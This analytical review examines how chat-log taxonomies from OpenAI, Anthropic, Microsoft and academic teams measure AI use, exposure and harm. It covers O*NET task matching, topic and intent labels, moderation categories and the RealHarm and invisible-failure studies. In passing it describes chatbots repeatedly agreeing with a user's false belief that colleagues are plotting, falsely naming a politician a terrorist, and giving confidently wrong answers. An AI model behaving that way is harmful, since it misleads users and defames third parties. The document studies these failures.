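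Even a perfectly accurate label for delegation wouldn't predict job losses. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if AI makes programmers 50% more productive, a company might hire fewer of them, or it might hire more because each now produces more. They therefore report what the AI does and what it helps with, and leave the effect on employment open. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 users, the people who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, or people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

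### Asking workers instead

Bick and colleagues started with workers rather than chats. They criticize chat data, and one of the colleagues, David Deming, helped produce some of it as a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 usage study.

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, nearly 14,000 workers gave their occupation. Each worker then saw the ten most important detailed activities that O\*NET lists for that occupation, selected the ones they did in their job, and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. Workers selected 4.7 activities on average.

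The participants came from a commercial panel, which isn't a random sample of the population, so Bick and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers to match the US government's labour survey. They also found that activities with high AI use in one round tended to have high use in the others, with correlations of about 0.75, which suggests that people weren't ticking boxes at random.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but no single activity had a usage rate above 70%. The activity explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Accounting for the individual worker as well raised this to 44%. Two people with the same job and tasks can therefore differ greatly in whether they use AI, and chat data can't show this because they exclude people who don't use it.

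Bick and colleagues then compared their survey with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For each source, they calculated the share of AI use that fell under each of the 332 intermediate activities. Perfect agreement between two sources would give a correlation of 1, but all six pairs were below 0.4. The survey's correlation was 0.34 with Anthropic's data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations between the companies' data were hardly higher, ranging from 0.08 for Anthropic and Microsoft to 0.38 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

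These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because a few very large categories dominate them. When Bick and colleagues compared only how the sources ranked activities by how common they are, the correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.69. The rankings are therefore moderately similar, but the estimates of how common the top activities are differ greatly.

Chat data are also much more concentrated. The ten largest activities accounted for 46% of use in Anthropic's data, 53% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's, compared with 22% in the survey. The table shows the largest activity in each source, with O\*NET's names shortened.

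| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's work | **4.1%** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

### Why editing looks so common

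More than 2.4% of workers edit documents, but for most occupations O\*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier has the text of a chat but usually not the user's job. When a lawyer pastes in a paragraph and asks for clearer wording, the chat may not show that it belongs to a legal brief, so "Edit written materials or documents" is the obvious choice.

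The same thing happens with research. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse some data, the request belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise" in O\*NET. A classifier would more naturally pick an activity about analysing data, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. As a result, activities with general names collect chats from people in many different jobs.

The survey's 0.1% is no better as a measure of editing, because workers saw only the activities listed for their own occupation. A lawyer who used AI to edit all day could not report it as editing. Earlier rounds asked about basic activities instead, and writing was the most common use of AI, as in OpenAI's data. So the chat logs probably show fairly well what people do with AI, but are a poor guide to their occupations. For this reason, Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities rather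 than by O\*NET's detailed tasks.

Missing job titles don't explain all of the disagreement. A task's share of chats also depends on how many people do the task and how many messages it takes. Bick and colleagues write this, in effect, as

chats about a task = w × a × n

Here w is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats needed each time. If debugging takes ten messages and checking a date takes one, debugging will get ten times the share in OpenAI's message counts, even if both tasks are equally common and the same number of people use AI for each. The survey counts each worker once per activity, however much they use AI for it.

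The users and dates differ too. Microsoft's conversations are from 2024, while the OpenAI data come from a release in February 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic data leave out employer accounts. Bick and colleagues couldn't work out how much each difference contributes.

Merging the 332 activities into nine very broad groups tests whether the datasets differ only because similar activities were confused with each other. After merging, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rose from 0.38 to 0.94, so those two datasets differ mostly in the details. But the survey's correlation with OpenAI's data reached only 0.58, and its correlation with Microsoft's data rose only from 0.10 to 0.20.

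### Exposure estimates and the wrong workers

Researchers often use chats to estimate which occupations are exposed to AI. They match each chat to a task, credit the occupations that include that task, and add up the results. If they match a chat to the wrong task, they credit the wrong occupations.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to edit something: 40 managers, 30 lawyers, 25 teachers and five professional editors. If O\*NET lists editing only for editors, all 100 chats count as use by editors. Editors then appear 20 times as exposed as they should, and the other 95 people don't appear at all. A government that used these figures to decide where to offer retraining would direct it to editors and overlook the managers, lawyers and teachers.

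In Anthropic's June 2026 edition, managers made up 23% of the Claude users surveyed, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if a manager's request for help with a memo were classified as writing. Either way, the 4% is a poor measure of how many managers use AI.

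Bick and colleagues name four studies that use occupation shares estimated from chats as a stand-in for exposure, including the Budget Lab at Yale's work on the US labour market. They conclude that these stand-ins are probably inaccurate and offer their survey results instead.

The survey also misses customer-service workers whom automated systems have already replaced, because it asks only people with jobs whether they use AI. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks said they used AI, but a receptionist who never uses it can still lose the job to a system that answers the phone. Anthropic's API data do include automated customer service, and the company rates customer-service representatives as more exposed for that reason. Estimates of job risk therefore need both survey and API data.

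Sorting by task can also cause members of the public to be counted as professionals. Handa and colleagues warn that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want advice about their own diet. In an exposure estimate, both count as dietitians' work. But the main concern may be the future of the job if a dietitian is asking, and bad advice that no dietitian will check if the person asking is a patient.

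Workers also ask for help outside their own field. According to TechInformed, an OpenAI report on this kind of use suggests that people with few colleagues to turn to may ask ChatGPT instead of a specialist. If a shop manager asks about employment law, the O\*NET label would suggest that a lawyer is using AI, when the more immediate risk is that no lawyer is involved.

Labeling widely shared tasks such as editing as "generic", instead of tying them to an occupation, can reduce these errors. Bick and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers now do this. Anthropic links survey answers to usage data under privacy protections, so it could also publish what people in each occupation do with Claude. This would cover only the people who answer the survey, but it would identify their occupations, which the chat text doesn't.

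### The case for a shared official list

A strong argument for O\*NET, despite these limitations, is that it lets researchers compare usage data from different sources. Bick and colleagues had to convert all four sources to the same 332 activities before they could discover that the sources disagreed. If each company had invented its own list of work tasks, readers could not have told whether a difference came from the users or from the category names.

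The official occupation codes link to wage data, so analysts can also check whether AI use is concentrated in well-paid jobs, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. Tomlinson and colleagues could compare their scores with an earlier prediction of which occupations language models would affect because both used O\*NET, and they found a correlation of 0.73.

The O\*NET database has limits that no classifier can fix. Handa and colleagues point out that its descriptions are static, so it has no category for new kinds of work that AI creates. The centre that maintains O\*NET collects new data continuously, but it can describe a job only after the job has existed for a while.

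Putka and colleagues review the limitations of usage-based measures and of asking experts to judge what AI can do. They propose 16 indices of AI's effect on work that the O\*NET programme could maintain itself, and they want the programme to depend as little as possible on outside data that has no guarantee of being maintained. This is a reasonable concern about company reports. For example, the main text of Anthropic's June 2026 edition gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation, which leaves a gap for anyone tracking that figure there.

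### Harms with no row

O\*NET lists what people do in paid jobs, so it has no category for a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night or someone who asks it how to hide an eating disorder. Adding more tasks wouldn't help, because neither use is part of anyone's job. A work filter like the one that removed 48% of the AI Observatory's conversations would probably discard these conversations before sorting.

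Google's list of daily activities, taken from the US government's American Time Use Survey, covers part of this gap. Iscenko and colleagues used it to find that government services and civic obligations took up almost 20 times as large a share of conversations as of people's time, which is useful to someone worried about wrong advice on benefits or visas. But the time-use categories also describe ordinary activities, so a conversation about despair would have to count as something like personal care or socialising.

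Misuse can be hard to find even when it resembles work. No occupation in O\*NET includes committing fraud as a task. A classifier that must choose one task would probably put a phishing email under marketing or business correspondence, and an attempt to break into a company's network under security testing. The statistics would then show slightly more marketing and security work. Microsoft's method allows a conversation to match no activity, so the unmatched conversations can be counted, but phishing emails could still match a writing activity.

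Task labels don't show whether the nurse got the right dose either. Microsoft's researchers did measure success, using thumbs-up clicks and a language model's judgement of whether the AI had completed the task. But a nurse who doesn't know the dose is wrong may well click thumbs-up.

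## Sorting by topic and user intent

Topic and intent schemes, unlike those based on jobs, have categories that fit a question about a rash or a break-up. OpenAI used such schemes to produce its general figures on ChatGPT use.

### OpenAI's topics and intents

For their 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues adapted a topic classifier that OpenAI's research teams were already using. It gives each message exactly one of 24 topics, such as tutoring, translation or recipes. Single messages often make little sense alone, so the classifier also reads up to ten earlier messages. Classifying whole conversations would have supplied more context, but some people keep one long conversation that jumps between subjects.

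The topics fall into seven groups, including "Other". Three of these groups made up nearly 80% of use in the 2025 study and are still the largest.

| Group | Some of its topics | 2025 study | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | Tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, creative ideas | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, personal messages, translation, fiction | 28.1% | 21.4% |
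| Seeking Information | Facts, products, recipes | 21.3% | About 20% |
| Technical Help, Multimedia, Self-Expression and Other | Programming, images, personal reflection | About 22% | About 30% |

A separate classifier labels each message's intent as Asking, Doing or Expressing. In the 2025 data, about 90% of Seeking Information messages were Asking, compared with 70% of Practical Guidance messages. Multimedia was about 80% Doing, and Technical Help was evenly split.

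Sorting by topic and sorting by intent help identify different risks. Topics show the fields in which a wrong answer could do damage, such as health. Intent indicates what the user will do with the reply. Someone who asks a question may act on bad advice, and someone who delegates a task may hand in work they didn't do. A school worried about cheating needs both kinds of information. Tutoring made up 10.2% of messages in 2025, but a request to write an essay would probably count as Writing, so the tutoring figure may cover much of the learning but miss most of the cheating.

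### What changed by September 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes data using the same categories. The latest edition, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), came out on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that it covers a million messages a month from adults. Between July 2024 and September 2026, Writing fell from 34.1% of messages to 21.4% and Technical Help from 13.5% to 4.6%, while Multimedia rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. Practical Guidance has been the largest group every month since March 2025. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

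Some of these changes may come from people switching products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and excludes Codex, the company's coding agent. When a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, their coding requests no longer count toward Technical Help, even if they use AI more than before. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

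*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that Seeking Information now makes up about one message in five and has grown less than earlier data suggested. Subtracting that share and the four that Rijo gives from 100% leaves roughly 17% for Self-Expression and Other together, which is more than Technical Help and Multimedia combined. Anyone using the series to look for distress should check how this 17% divides, because people confiding in a chatbot call for a very different response from messages the classifier couldn't place.

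Old and new figures may not be comparable, even when the categories stay the same. In the 2025 study, non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Version 3.0 restated the earlier months, and its non-work share rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Someone who joined the two series would conclude that non-work use had recently fallen, although it rose by 19 percentage points within the new series.

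OpenAI used the same classification instructions for both. It also enlarged the sample, but this can't explain the gap, since even 50,000 random messages would give a margin of error below half a percentage point. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model that classifies the messages or the accounts that remain after deletions and opt-outs.

Readers can also mistake a difference between settings for a trend. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task at work as outside it. This finding compares use at work with use outside work, although the title suggests a shift over time. The 2025 study found a shift in the opposite direction. Asking and Doing were about equal in mid-2024, but a year later Asking had reached 52% and Doing had declined.

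### Several labels for one message

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) presents a much finer scheme, TUNA. It groups 57 request types, such as "direct fact question", "translation" and "feasibility assessment", into 14 strategies, and groups those into six modes: information seeking, information processing, procedural guidance, content creation, social interaction and "meta-conversation". The last covers messages that manage the conversation itself, such as telling the chatbot to play a role.

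The team built the scheme by hand from 1,193 conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT. They read 899 of them, named what the users were doing and compared the resulting list with earlier research. They then tested the scheme on the other 294. All 1,247 user messages in the test fitted a category. The request types include "uninterpretable" and "abandoned", which makes full coverage easier to achieve, but the team also found no need to add a mode or strategy.

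TUNA allows several labels for one message. The nurse's fourth message would get "social etiquette" for the thanks, "background information" for the sixth night shift, and "emotional expression" for the hopelessness. OpenAI's intent classifier would label the whole message Expressing, the same label it would give a plain "thanks".

TUNA deliberately leaves out topics and motives. A question about the population of Tokyo and one about the lethal dose of a medicine are both direct fact questions, though the second could come from a novelist, a pharmacist or someone in danger. Shelby and colleagues expect analysts to add labels for topic and safety where they need them. They left an automatic classifier to later work and note that some boundaries between categories are subjective. TUNA is therefore better suited to close reading than to statistics on millions of messages.

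### Health as the main subject or as one of several

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* measures the same topic with and without the single-label rule. It analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, drawn from a panel of people in the United States who agreed to share their chats. The figures cover 65,689 adults. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine came first with 10.2%, ahead of work and making images.

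OpenAI has no separate group for health among its seven. It puts the topic under Practical Guidance, along with tutoring and how-to advice. Both rankings can be right, because which category is largest depends on how finely each list divides its topics. If the Rutgers list had separate entries for medicines, symptoms and fitness, health might not have come first.

When the Rutgers team also had a classifier check every conversation for health, whatever its main subject, the share rose to 22%. Part of the increase comes from a broader definition that includes emotional support, but that accounts for only a fifth of these health conversations, and without it the share would still be about 17.6%. The single label therefore misses many conversations in which health comes up alongside something else, as it might in a letter to an insurer or a request for diabetic-friendly recipes.

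Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported a lower count from OpenAI, with health care making up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. In Rutgers University's study, 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. These figures can all be correct, since one counts messages worldwide, two count conversations in an American panel and one counts people. The 49% is probably the most useful to a medical regulator because it shows how many people could receive bad advice.

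The panel also shows how one topic can contain unrelated risks. About 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Of these, 53% (about 4.1% of all conversations) concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% (about 3.4% of all conversations) concerned society at large. Someone worried that people lose benefits because of wrong advice would start with the personal conversations, while someone studying influence on voters would start with those about society.

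### Four countries, sorted two ways

*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) sorts the same conversations by OpenAI's categories and by clustering. Comparing the two can show what the fixed taxonomy hides.

Their study relied on data donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users, whom they recruited through Clickworker, a platform where people do small online jobs for pay. Each participant exported their entire ChatGPT history, and a program on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload. Participants also gave their age and gender, whereas OpenAI has to infer gender from first names. They collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

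The researchers applied the fixed taxonomy by giving a small OpenAI model the company's published definitions and instructions. Practical Guidance made up 28.8% of conversations, Seeking Information 22.0%, Writing 21.5% and Technical Help 8.5%. These shares are close to OpenAI's worldwide figures, so a reader might conclude that people in the four countries use ChatGPT much as everyone else does.

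The researchers then clustered each country's conversations separately and found between 36 and 53 topics per country. This time the countries looked quite different.

| Use | Where clustering found it | OpenAI's closest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Largest cluster in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%) | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care, within Practical Guidance |
| Urdu–English translation | Largest cluster in Pakistan (7.2%) | Translation, within Writing |
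| Religion | Prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan | None of its own |
| Online earning | Among the top five in India (5.7%) and Pakistan (5.9%) | None of its own |
| Self-reflection and emotional conversations | Among the top five in Brazil (5.5%) | Relationships and personal reflection, within Self-Expression |

In Nigeria, current affairs was the second-largest cluster, at 7.0%.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that several of these clusters have no counterpart in OpenAI's taxonomy. This is true of religion and online earning, but translation and self-reflection are among the 24 topics and disappear only when analysts combine those topics into seven groups. OpenAI could keep translation visible just by publishing a label that its classifier already assigns, but it would need a new category to count religious questions.

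These uses also carry different risks. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to translate a contract may be unable to spot a mistake, and someone looking for ways to earn money online may be steered towards a scam. The study has no data on outcomes, so it can't show how often either happens.

The researchers used Anthropic's labels for purpose and found that 20.8% of conversations were for work and 19.6% were for coursework. Most conversations in every country were personal. Keeping only work conversations would have removed almost four-fifths of the data, including most of the uses in the table.

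The participants don't represent the populations of their countries. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All did paid online work, which probably inflates the share of conversations about online earning. The study also misses people who use AI through WhatsApp or prefer Gemini. Brazil's participants were older and more often women than India's, which may explain part of the difference in health questions.

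Heavy users also dominate the statistics. The quarter of participants with the fewest conversations had at most 15 each, so together they contributed no more than about 2% of the data.

The size of a cluster also depends on the researchers' decisions. They aimed for about 50 topics per country, and a different target could have changed which topic was largest. When they combined related clusters into broad themes, health's share in Brazil rose from 9.2% to 17.3%.

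These limits make the shares poor estimates for whole countries, but they matter much less for comparing the two schemes, because any bias in who took part affects both.

### How the definition of Expressing moves the number

In OpenAI's 2025 study, Expressing made up 11% of messages. By the end of the four-country study, it made up roughly a fifth of conversations in each country. This doesn't necessarily mean that people in those countries confide in ChatGPT twice as often, because the two studies may define Expressing differently.

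OpenAI defines Expressing as neither Asking nor Doing, so it is partly a catch-all that can include greetings, thanks and stray remarks. It excludes any message that contains a request, however distressed the writer is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead define Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and add an "Other" category for the rest.

Suppose a user writes, "I've barely slept since my mother died. Can I take two of these tablets?" Under OpenAI's definition this is Asking, but under the four-country study's newer definition the classifier could label it either Asking or Expressing. A message of accidental keystrokes would be Expressing under OpenAI's definition and Other under the newer one. The newer definition therefore adds some messages to Expressing and removes others, so its effect on the category's total is hard to predict.

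The studies also count different units. OpenAI labels messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella label each user message and then give the conversation its most common label, which would hide the nurse's fourth message.

One of the researchers read 100 Expressing conversations from each country. In nearly all of them, the user asked for information or advice, or for a task to be done. One person listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do. Hardly any of these conversations would count as Expressing under OpenAI's definition.

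A check of the labels points the same way. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Only 35% of the conversations that the model had called Expressing got that label from the researcher (the model's precision). The model did find 78% of those that the researcher considered Expressing (its recall). A rough correction is

corrected share = labelled share × precision / recall

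For a labelled share of 20%, this gives 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9%. That is slightly below OpenAI's 11%, so the apparent doubling may come mostly from labelling. The 9% is a rough estimate because so few conversations were checked, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the uncorrected share as an upper bound.

Most of the disagreements involved conversations with both a personal disclosure and a request. Better instructions could make the labels more consistent, but any single label would still omit part of such a conversation, either the grief (under "Asking") or the question about tablets (under "Expressing"). The danger may come from the combination, because a safe answer depends on the person's state of mind. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make a similar point about safety tests that treat emotional support and task completion separately.

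This loss also makes trends harder to interpret. Among 449 long-term users, the Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, while Asking fell by 10.6 points. These users may have been asking for just as much help but telling ChatGPT more about themselves. The researchers can't tell whether users had learned that context improves the answers or newer models had led them to share more.

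An analyst can avoid the problem by replacing the three-way choice with two yes-or-no questions: does the user want something, and does the user disclose something personal? The message about the tablets then gets a yes to both, and the analyst can count how often requests and personal disclosures occur together.

### A small dangerous group in a large category

Broad categories can also hide a harm even when every label is correct. Suppose 29% of an invented set of 100,000 conversations belong to one category, about the size of Practical Guidance. A subgroup of that category, perhaps people asking how to stop taking a medicine, makes up 1% of all conversations. One in ten of those conversations leads to harm, compared with one in a thousand in the rest of the category.

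| | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Rest of the category | 28,000 | 28 | 0.1% |
| Whole category | 29,000 | 128 | 0.44% |

The category's rate is less than a twentieth of the subgroup's. In general, if s is the subgroup's share of all conversations, c the category's share, and h₁ and h₂ the harm rates in the subgroup and the rest, then

category harm rate = (s × h₁ + (c − s) × h₂) / c

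The average can mislead a safety team about where to focus. Another category of the same size with a uniform harm rate of 0.5% would rank as slightly more dangerous, although nobody in it faces a risk close to one in ten. A warning shown to everyone in the first category would reach 28,000 people who hardly need it, while a warning shown only to the high-risk subgroup would reach 1,000 people and address 78% of the harm.

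Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. A reviewer who reads 500 conversations from the whole category would expect about 17 from the subgroup and only two harmful ones, which the reviewer could easily dismiss as chance. A reviewer who reads 500 from the subgroup would expect 50 harmful ones.

If the subgroup doubled while the category stayed the same size, the number of harmful conversations would rise from 128 to 227, but the published 29% would not change.

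### The case for coarse categories

Coarse categories still have advantages, especially for comparing groups of users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could compare their results with OpenAI's only because they used its categories. Their own clusters revealed more, but each country had a different set, so to compare countries they had to group the clusters into ten themes by matching keywords. They acknowledge that the grouping lost information and that some clusters matched several themes.

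Broad headings also remain usable for longer. "Writing" meant much the same in 2024 and 2026, so its decline is informative, whereas a list of 500 narrow uses from 2024 would probably need constant revision. In its February 2026 report on Signals, OpenAI argues that policymakers lack consistent reference points and that public debate therefore relies on anecdotes. A stable series helps with that, provided readers don't mix figures from different versions.

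Privacy is another reason, though it matters more for smaller populations. Rijo reports that OpenAI suppresses any figure based on 100 or fewer messages. In a worldwide monthly sample of a million, this hides only topics with 0.01% of messages or less. But a country that sends 0.5% of all messages would contribute only about 5,000 to the sample, so a topic would need more than 2% of them to appear. Relationships and Personal Reflection made up 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study, and at that share it would be missing from the country's figures. The random noise that OpenAI adds also distorts small counts more than large ones.

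Privacy therefore justifies broad groups in tables for small countries, but not leaving health out of a worldwide chart. A topic with 5% of messages would have about 50,000 in the monthly sample, 500 times the threshold. OpenAI could keep its seven groups for comparisons over time and also publish worldwide figures for the detailed topics. For health and other subjects where mistakes are harmful, it could check every message separately, as the Rutgers team did with conversations.

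## Sorting by harm or rule violation

Topic and task labels show only where harm could occur, while harm taxonomies identify the harm itself. Most harm taxonomies were first built for other purposes, such as blocking forbidden requests or comparing models before release. They can serve those purposes well and still miss much of the harm in ordinary conversations.

### Policies, hazard lists and catalogues

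A usage policy tells customers what they may and may not do with a product. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mentions the usage policies as a separate set of rules for people who use ChatGPT and the API. Companies rely on moderation labels, which software attaches to single requests or replies, to enforce such rules across millions of messages. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers has labels for hate, harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. The labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from this tool.

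A moderation label can lead a company to block a reply or close an account. A short list of strictly defined labels suits moderation because an innocent person can lose their account over a wrong label.

Benchmarks use hazard lists to compare models. AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how models respond to risky prompts. According to *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons reviewed earlier taxonomies and interviewed experts to choose 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. People and programs then produced test prompts for these categories. The comparison is fair because every model gets the same kinds of prompt, but the scores, like those of any benchmark, don't measure actual use.

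Researchers also compile broad catalogues of possible harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects more than a thousand risks from published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation and human-computer interaction. It also records whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, and whether it does so intentionally. Planners can use it to look for gaps in their own lists, though it omits some harms that users report.

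Before leading the work on TUNA, Renee Shelby led the development of a taxonomy of "sociotechnical" harms, which arise from how technology and society interact. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) summarises its five types. Representational harm reinforces unjust hierarchies between groups, for example through stereotypes. Allocative harm deprives people of money or opportunities, such as a loan. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harm damages relations between people and includes loss of privacy and well-being. Social system harm covers large-scale effects, for example on politics or the environment.

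A catalogue can also start from real incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues at the AI-testing company Giskard reviewed over 700 reports and kept the 68 cases in which all or much of the conversation was public. From these they derived ten hazard categories, including misinformation and bad guidance for vulnerable people. They considered only damage to the organisation that ran the chatbot, such as bad publicity or a lawsuit.

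| List | What gets the label | Who does the harm | What has no place in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies and moderation labels | A request or reply, usually one message | A user who breaks the rules | A polite answer that is wrong; growing dependence on a chatbot |
| AILuminate | A model's reply to a prepared prompt | Usually a user with a dangerous request and a model that complies | Uses that the test's designers didn't think of |
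| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk from a published framework | A person, an AI system or something else | How often the risk occurs |
| Sociotechnical harms | An effect on people or society | The system and the organisations behind it | A conversation whose effects nobody has followed up |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | A reported incident | Mostly the model | Harm that stayed private or didn't hurt the chatbot's owner |

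The third column affects where analysts look. Those who expect harm to come from bad users search the requests, while those who expect it from the model have to read the replies. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of their incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. Deliberate abuse is probably more common than that, because a fraudster has no reason to publish a chat that worked. But the incidents show that people who follow the rules can run into serious problems.

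### One message at a time

If the chatbot had told the nurse a dose that was too high, a moderation system would probably have let every message through, because the question was legitimate, the reply contained nothing forbidden, and the person in danger was a patient who took no part in the conversation. Such a system also misses harm that builds up over many conversations, like the nurse's growing isolation.

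A system that judges messages separately gives each one a score, x, and raises a flag if the highest score exceeds a threshold, t:

flag if max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) > t

Harm that builds up over time depends more closely on the sum of the scores. In an invented example, a user who believes that colleagues are plotting against them asks a chatbot for its opinion 60 times in a month. The chatbot agrees a little each time, and each reply scores 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags none of the replies, although their scores add up to 6. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch this user, but also everyone else who ever received a mildly agreeable reply. The better solution is to assess each user's whole history for whether the chatbot kept confirming a false belief.

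Harm to third parties poses a different problem because the conversation doesn't contain the facts needed to classify it. In one RealHarm incident, a user asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot who is a terrorist, and it named Maria Renske Schaake, a Dutch politician. The user had made no forbidden request, and a filter for abusive language would have found none. Recognising the harm would have required knowing that the accusation was false.

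Le Jeune and colleagues tested how many of the 68 incidents existing moderation systems would have caught. To count false alarms, they also rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation to remove the misbehaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8 | 0 |
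| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, given RealHarm's categories | 61 | 5 |

OpenAI's tool raised no false alarms, so it may be quite accurate for the categories on its list. But it has no label for misinformation, which was involved in more than a third of the incidents, and it can't assess a whole conversation. GPT-4o did much better when given the full conversation and a list of categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had derived from these same incidents. The test can't show which advantage mattered more. The test is also small, and the systems date from 2025 or earlier. Its results are better read as evidence of a mismatch between moderation lists and public incidents than as a detection rate for harm in general.

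### What 791 measures examine

Researchers who design tests of AI ethics have also concentrated on what they can check without following users. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 257 papers and collected 791 measures meant to show whether an AI system follows an ethical principle. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust.

For each measure, the team identified the hazard it could reveal and the type of sociotechnical harm that hazard might cause. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, meaning something bad that people actually experience. The HONEST score, for example, gives the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high score indicates a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the sentences or how readers felt.

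Of the measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how people interacted with that output (some measures fell into more than one category). Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions over time. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so it was often unclear whether anyone should act on even a correct result.

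The totals for each type of harm can give a false impression of coverage. Interpersonal harm had the most measures, 231, but nearly half concerned privacy and none concerned technology-facilitated violence. The 205 measures of social system harm dealt with whether people can understand a system or how much energy it consumes, and none dealt with political or cultural effects. An auditor who looked only at the five totals could easily assume that some measures covered AI's effect on elections.

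The main search covered papers up to August 2023, and most of the measures were for systems with a single application, such as deciding on loans. Research on chatbots has grown a lot since then and may have filled some of the gaps. Assigning measures to harm types also took judgement. Two researchers labelled the first 100 measures independently, and the lead author then labelled most of the rest. The finding that whole subjects are missing is more reliable than the exact percentages, because a few disputed labels wouldn't change it.

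### Failures without a complaint

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* suggests that a company would miss most failures if it instead relied on user complaints to find them. In the study's 100,000 WildChat conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 62,557 in which something had gone wrong. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and a clear sign in 12%, while the remaining 9% were mixed.

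Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant, and neither side notices. In a "confidence trap", it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Only 10 conversations fell into the residual category, "mystery failure", so the other types cover nearly everything the classifier labelled an invisible failure.

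The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. Among conversations with several user messages, 50% of failures were invisible. This figure is still high, and it is a better guide to how often people stay silent when they could complain. Walkaways are also ambiguous, because satisfied users leave without commenting too.

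The failure labels also warrant some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But both models worked from the same short report of warning signs, which they and a third model had prepared. When each read the transcripts without the report, kappa was 0.62, so some of the higher agreement may come from the shared report.

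Newer models fail much less often. When Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four of them, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, though again these users could not object in a second message.

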